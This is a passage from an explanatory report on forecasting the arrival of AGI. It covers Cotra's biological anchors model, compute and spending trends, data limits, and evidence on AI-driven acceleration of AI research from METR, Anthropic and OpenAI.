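| Neural network, medium horizon | Each data point lasts 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
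| Neural network, long horizon | Each data point lasts 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. After a rapid rise to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The median forecast was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In the model, the chance of transformative AI was 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

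### Sensitivity to the brain estimate

The brain estimate affects the neural network calculations more than once, because a higher estimate of the brain's computing power implies a larger AI, and a larger AI needs more data. Cotra assumed that the data needed grows with the AI's size raised to the power of 0.8, so an AI ten times larger would need about six times as much data and about 63 times as much training compute.

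Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold on either side of 10¹⁵. If the top of the range is right, training takes about 4,000 times as much compute as it would at 10¹⁵. How long this delays the forecast depends on when the extra compute is needed. Once spending has reached Cotra's ceiling, further gains come only from cheaper chips and better algorithms, which on her assumptions take about four years for each tenfold gain. The delay would then be about 15 years.

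Shifting the forecast date by decades takes more than a modest change in the biological inputs, although Sarma and colleagues warn that a modest change can be enough. Some detailed models of single neurons suggest that matching the brain takes 10²¹ operations a second, and a figure that high could delay the forecast date by more than forty years. But Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

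Changing several inputs together also has a large effect. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's median was 2090 under her conservative settings and 2040 under her aggressive ones. When Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the headline charts widely.

### What later data did to the forecast

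The brain estimate turned out to matter less than the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had barely researched. In 2025 John Crox compared her forecast's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had since collected, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses the results. Cotra had been close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they had improved by about 200%.

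Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute alone grew about 3.6-fold and algorithms also became three times as efficient each year.

The assumed growth rate can move the forecast date by about ten years. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate is about 300 billion times the compute that GPT-3 needed. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 21 years, in 2041, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in about 11, in 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she expected spending growth to level off.

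She had taken the trend in algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the task. It is much slower on easy tasks such as matching a 2012 image classifier, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

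In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

The new date is close to many current forecasts, but this agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. The data corrected the growth rates, but they can't confirm how much compute AGI needs until somebody builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the method, doubted that the brain reveals much about that amount, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's view, no such shift had happened by early 2026.

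A criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has held up better. He argued that the model should have used a range of values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, and that using a single fixed value made its dates look more certain than they were. That helps explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that forecasters now consider typical. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) goes further and argues that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. Cotra's caveats did identify the right weakness, since she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. But the report was more than 200 pages long, and Epoch AI thought that few people had read it in full, so many people probably knew the date but not the caveat.

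### Compute and spending in 2026

Companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, so growth rates are easier to establish than totals. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, and Sarma and colleagues estimate four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

Wiblin (July 2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the world's AI computing capacity was tripling every year. He put the AI industry's capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. A year earlier, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had together planned to spend more than $300 billion. The two figures may not cover the same companies, but they suggest that spending has grown quickly.

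Not all of that money buys extra computing. The price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past ten years. But since December 2025, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, has risen by half. Demand has grown faster than supply, and chipmakers are adding only about 20% a year to their stock of machines that print advanced chips. Newer chips still do more computing per dollar, so the rent on an H100 overstates the problem. But if compute prices in general stop falling, any forecast that assumes the old trend will give dates that are too early.

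Genewein and colleagues think the past decade's growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least 2030, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand.

### Is the spending itself a forecast?

Sarma and colleagues describe the investment as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. No earlier AI boom drew comparable investment. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, less than a thousandth of the industry's spending in 2026.

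AI spending may be a weak signal of when AGI will arrive. The companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts aren't separate pieces of evidence. A few very large companies hold most of the money and have few other investments that look as attractive. A company may also spend because it fears a rival, whatever it believes about AGI.

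A company's managers might spend heavily on AGI if they thought that a competitor had a 10% chance of building it within five years and that coming second would ruin the company. They could do so while believing there was a 90% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. Their spending would show that they take early AGI seriously, but it would be very weak evidence of their median date.

Ordinary sales may explain much of the rest. Wiblin calculates that the data centres companies are building in 2026 will need to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to reach combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by December. Companies are still using some chips at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture, which gives owners longer to recover the cost. If revenue keeps growing for another couple of years, the industry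 could become profitable without superintelligence. An investor who expects no AGI for decades could therefore still fund a data centre.

The spending is thus weak evidence of when informed people expect AGI. It matters much more as an input, because the money buys compute whatever the buyer's motive. A forecaster who has already put the spending into a compute model counts it twice by also citing it as independent support for the model's date.

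### What happens if compute growth slows

Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon. They started from two trends. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and development grew exponentially at nearly the same rate over roughly the same years.

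Their model has two equations:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

In the first, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *A × C* is effective compute. The function *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means each percentage gain becomes harder as algorithms improve. More compute therefore raises the time horizon both because developers can train larger systems and because researchers can run more experiments to improve algorithms.

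The derivation takes four steps:

1. The first equation implies that the growth rate of *Y* equals ε times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*. Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
2. The second equation implies that the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. With compute growing as fast as it has been, *A* gets halfway there within months.
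3. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of the time horizon is then ε × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of research compute.
4. Both growth rates were constant from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, the two rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

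The causal claim comes from the equations, because the two trends can't establish it by themselves. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one drives the other.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one consequence of the model separately. Within a family of AI models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They checked this in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, inferring the time horizon of most models from other benchmarks. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after adjusting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. They estimated ε at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon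 about 2.8 times longer.

The test covers only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The paper doesn't present the test as decisive. It also uses the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of about twofold to 37-fold.

### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate, and that the amount of compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, the growth of OpenAI's compute stays close to its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

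Extending the simple trend gives a projected date of 2029 for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% success. Accounting for the slowdown moves that date to 2033 and delays the projected date for 80% success by seven years.

The delay is longer for 80% reliability because that standard takes longer to reach, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. The 50% and 80% standards can be far apart. METR's rule of thumb is that an AI completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% time horizon every time, a third some of the time and a third never. More attempts help only with the tasks it completes some of the time.

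The delays grow further if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. Allowing for it raised the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success from two years to seven.

The opposite possibility, a software-only explosion in which AI improves itself without more chips, can't occur in this model because its second equation makes experimental compute the only input to better algorithms. Adding a million AI researchers at no cost would not change the result. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model excludes such an explosion, and say that their forecast holds only while compute remains the bottleneck, or until an explosion begins.

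In a version of the model where human researchers also contribute to progress and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%, close to the original 50%. Including human researchers therefore changes the result little. But this version doesn't cover AI systems that do research, whose number could grow far faster than a company's staff.

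### The model against the 2026 data

Time horizons have grown faster than the model's original trend. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 they had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. The best systems were often completing tasks of 12 to 24 hours by that July, whereas the old pace would have taken them from Claude Opus 4.5's nearly five hours in late 2025 to about ten. These numbers are rough because METR had run out of sufficiently difficult tasks.

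Going from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time raises the growth rate by 75%. If the two rates were still proportional, research compute would also have had to grow 75% faster than before, and there is little sign of that. World capacity has been tripling each year, or doubling about every seven and a half months. This comparison is imperfect because the model concerns one company's research compute, and a company can move chips from serving customers to research. Still, such a shift would have to be very large to account for the whole acceleration.

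Another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which the second equation leaves out. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly for that reason. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, though Wiblin warns that coding is only one part of AI research. The 2024 change of pace also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use more compute while answering and which nobody would have predicted from training compute alone.

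These results count against strict proportionality, but they don't show that compute has stopped mattering, since AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to test ideas.

The faster pace would also remove most of the seven-year delay. In spring 2026 METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours, which is fewer than six doublings short of a month of work (about 160 hours). At seven months each, those doublings would take until the second half of 2029, well into the projected slowdown. At four months each, they would finish in early 2028, around the time the slowdown is due to begin. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had extended a trend of one doubling every 170 days and put the same milestone in about 2029, with little confidence because compute growth might slow towards the end of that period.

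The slowdown is less certain than it was, because OpenAI made its projections before AI companies' revenue took off in 2026, and higher revenue lets them buy more chips. But money can't quickly increase the supply of chip-making machines. Seven years is probably too long for this milestone. Still, among milestones that need far more compute than companies can buy before 2028, a slowdown delays the more distant ones longer.

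### Running out of text

Developers trained the first large language models mainly on text that people had written, and the supply of that text is limited. In 2022 a reader of Cotra's update compared her estimate that transformative AI would need 22 trillion data points with a rough estimate that developers could use about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. The lower figure left out emails, private conversations and audio transcripts.

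That year, research on a Google DeepMind model called Chinchilla made the problem look worse. Cotra had assumed that an AI ten times larger needs about six times as much data. The Chinchilla results suggested that it needs ten times as much to make the best use of its compute. Developers can get by with less data if they spend more on compute, so a shortage of text makes progress more expensive before stopping it.

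Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. AI progress sped up in 2026, the first year of that range. Developers had found another source of training material, so the speed-up doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

Some new training data is synthetic, meaning that AI systems generate it themselves. Some comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A coding exercise with an automatic test can supply useful feedback repeatedly without new human text. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI might get past the shortage of human text fairly smoothly by training on data from its own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

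Problems whose answers a computer can check then replace text as the scarce resource. Software and mathematics have plenty of them. Wiblin reports that METR and others regard the density of feedback as the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest, which fits how quickly coding has advanced. Managing staff or negotiating with a supplier provides much less of this feedback, and robots need physical-world data that the internet barely contains. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems has produced more uneven and less general skills than people expected.

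How far compute trends can support a date for AGI depends partly on whether developers can produce training feedback for tasks beyond software. METR measures time horizons on clearly specified software tasks, where feedback is easiest to produce, so its measurements would barely reflect a shortage elsewhere. A forecast for the automated coder can rely fairly heavily on those trends, but a forecast for AI that can do most cognitive work also has to assume that developers will find a way to train it on tasks where no program can check the answers.

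## Research breakthroughs and AI that speeds up AI research

New estimates of how fast researchers are improving AI, and of how much AI is helping them, can shift a forecast by years within days. In November 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the biggest reason was a single report on this subject. New data on compute and spending seldom have such a large effect, because both grow fairly smoothly.

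In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that the growth of AI's abilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress, such as better neural network designs or better training data. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations, fourfold growth a year, the trend for the largest training runs, would have passed 4 × 10²⁶ by then. Anthropic therefore reached the frontier with less training compute than the trend would suggest, although Kaplan still considers compute possibly the most important input to AI research.

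Better algorithms also make AI more useful for finding the next improvement, and this feedback could lead to recursive self-improvement. Slightly different estimates of how strong the feedback is produce very different forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because each improvement changes how quickly later ones come.

### How the AI Futures Model dates the automated coder

The AI Futures Model simulates this feedback at a leading AI company. It requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an automated coder, which forecasters can now set in three ways.

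The original method uses the trend in existing systems to convert a required time horizon into effective compute. Forecasters don't know which time horizon to require. They also disagree about whether horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and their answers can produce very different dates.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. A simplified version needs only three numbers:

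*months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

None of the three numbers is well established. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, because a METR study had found a range of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 that spring, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In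 an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave answers that averaged 4. If uplift in August was really 1.2, the same formula gives May 2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's figure.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, these figures mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the last survey covered an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because he gave weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated uplift.

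In the third method, forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn, then find the matching score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so the forecasters assumed slower growth than Anthropic's recent tenfold a year.

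All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, so he hadn't adjusted them to match. Still, he guessed all of them himself, and someone who expects fast progress is likely to choose inputs that lead to early dates each time.

### From faster coding to top-expert-dominating AI

In the full model, coding uplift can speed up research well before the automated coder arrives. The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into one total, and researchers can implement and run more experiments as that total grows. The results of those experiments raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more of the coding.

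In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve. Lifland and colleagues set the top of the curve slightly above 100%, so that AI reaches full automation at some finite level of ability. They thought a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because people would always remain better at a few important tasks.

Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on research taste and on compute for experiments. In the model, AI's research taste improves along with its general abilities. Lifland's central assumption is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times that of the median researcher, so research could still gain a lot from AI improving beyond an ordinary professional standard. His colleague Brendan Halstead pointed to preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research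 taste. The tests used problems with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence of Claude's ability to choose a direction for a whole research programme.

A superhuman AI researcher then improves AI until it reaches the top-expert-dominating threshold. In August the group added to its model the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Earlier versions had let improvements take effect too quickly, and the correction made very sudden jumps less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, because real research has more steps than the model includes.

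The model doesn't let AI speed up chip design or production. Including that effect would make long delays after the automated coder less likely. The model also has no separate limit on training data, and Lifland guessed that adding one would make the forecast date a little later.

### Four forecasts before November 2026

The table gives the medians of the group's two longest-standing forecasters.

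| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, calls the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland's median of 2030 was for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model.

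In December 2025 the group replaced that model with the AI Futures Model. The group had come to think that AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* assumed, and so would help less on the way to full coding automation, which pushed the forecast dates back.

Within about three months, measured progress had outpaced the new estimates. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and adopted METR's revised time-horizon measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

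Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so at four months per doubling this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. This part of the revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no benchmark could settle. Sales, however, supported the more favourable view of AI coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

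The August revision came mostly from the two new methods. The forecasters remained very uncertain. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and conducted about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

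METR estimated that progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The strongest public evidence for the speedup comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change.

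Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, with the caveat that this share was very uncertain. People were still directing the work, and Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Staff surveys suggested a much larger effect. In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into answering, and finishing their own tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

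METR also identified ways its main estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research.

### The step to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

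Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings to calculate how much of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change in proportional terms, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI's contribution didn't reach that level until five months later.

Making all of a company's staff 1.7 times as productive would make progress less than 1.7 times as fast, because research also needs compute. If, with a fixed number of chips, progress grows with the square root of the work staff do, they would have to be about 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

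The group next estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
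| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further acceleration from automation. The February date includes that acceleration and is also based on a higher starting point. In a typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

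The February date deserves the least trust, because it relies on the few simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the model that produced them had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, though they doubted that any would change the overall result.

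The other methods are not very independent, since several use Anthropic's data and assume that a rapid trend seen over about one year will continue. Even so, they arrive at 2027 or 2028 with fairly simple arithmetic, so the group's forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on the full model.

The forecasters give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. To do so, they must also expect a superhuman AI researcher to extend AI's abilities to law, management and other white-collar work within months. METR's report contains much less evidence about that step than about the current speed of research.

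### How the date changes with the assumed speed-up

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on METR's estimate. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher is three years away at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If progress now runs at a constant *p* times that pace, the wait is 3 ÷ *p* years. If the pace starts at *p* and doubles every year, the wait *t* satisfies:

*p × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2 = 3*

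Starting in November 2026, the two assumptions give these dates:

| Current pace compared with the past | The pace stays constant | The pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Early 2029 | Spring 2028 |
| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 3 times | November 2027 | August 2027 |

METR's plausible range moves the date by about 16 months if the pace is constant, but by less than eight months if the pace keeps doubling.

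The three-year starting distance is an assumption. If the true distance is six years, the date moves from May 2028 to November 2029 at a constant doubled pace, but only from November 2027 to the middle of 2028 if the pace keeps doubling. People who expect strong feedback can therefore be badly wrong about how hard the remaining research is and still forecast a date within the next two years.

The public data don't show which column is closer to the truth. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate of improvement after October 2025 with the average rate before it. A company whose progress jumped to a new, steady rate in late 2025 could produce the same figure as one whose progress was still accelerating.

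### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that such a jump may have happened. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

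Epoch AI measured the earlier change and found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, it found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The speed-up may therefore have been largest in the kinds of work that companies trained their models to do.

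METR accepts part of this explanation. It thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. If so, nostalgebraist could be right about what started the acceleration and METR about what sustains it. The public index can't separate AI's contribution from the other causes, because the total rate could stay steady while AI's share of it grew.

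Another reader, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits well with a one-off jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would make the speed-up smaller but not remove it. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an article on the writer Ramez Naam's website, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

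Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might settle the matter from METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would also increase the risks METR worries about.

Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI, and the case for continuing acceleration depends heavily on that share. They can still check that Anthropic sped up, because they can see the index scores. METR is somewhat independent of AI companies. It takes no payment from them for its work, although they give it access and free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report for understating the acceleration (Boston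 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence later in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the approximate number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A lower value means better predictions.

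In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities on text from OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model reached about 0.76 and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A model starting at 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

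OpenAI attributes the sevenfold change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, so the figure doesn't show that AI made research seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, similarly argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with a large stock of unused compute. If so, some of the rapid fall came from catching up, and the fall would slow once the company had used its backlog.

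The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI used a small amount of test text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later system was far more capable.

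This is because much of the improvement in Kaplan's data came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which doesn't affect this measure of loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but AECI scores of 127 and 149, according to IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. Loss can therefore fall slowly while models improve quickly, and a sudden fall doesn't show how much more useful a model will be.

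Pachocki's prediction for 2027 bears more directly on recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as it has in mathematics. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, so the kind of progress he predicts has already begun. However, the historical loss curve is weak evidence for his prediction.

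### Tidy tests and messy work

Unlike people working on benchmark tasks, researchers often have to work out what the problem is, and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was good. Wiblin considers the gap between benchmark tasks and research one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tries to measure the gap between benchmark-based estimates and AI's performance on real tasks, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. It estimates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths estimated from the ECI and METR's benchmark were 33 to 41 times longer.

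Some gap between the time horizons on the benchmark and on OpenAI's real tasks was to be expected, because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If both measures grew at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. The article's more serious objection is that the gap was widening, because the time horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

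The required success rate makes a large difference. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent that fails half the time can still save an expert many hours if the expert can spot its failures quickly, but it can't replace the expert, as a superhuman AI researcher must.

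Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve AI models. OpenAI concluded that people remained central to its research. AI assistance could therefore have roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR found, even though agents did poorly on messy work. The poor results are stronger evidence against assuming that the last tasks left to people will be as easy to automate as the first.

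Better measurement may not settle this question soon. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Experiments still need chips

AI can write code much faster than a company can test it on large models. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model enabled staff to merge eight times as much code into the company's software, but METR cautioned that code output is hard to convert into research productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would at most double the researcher's speed, unless AI also helped with the other half of the work.

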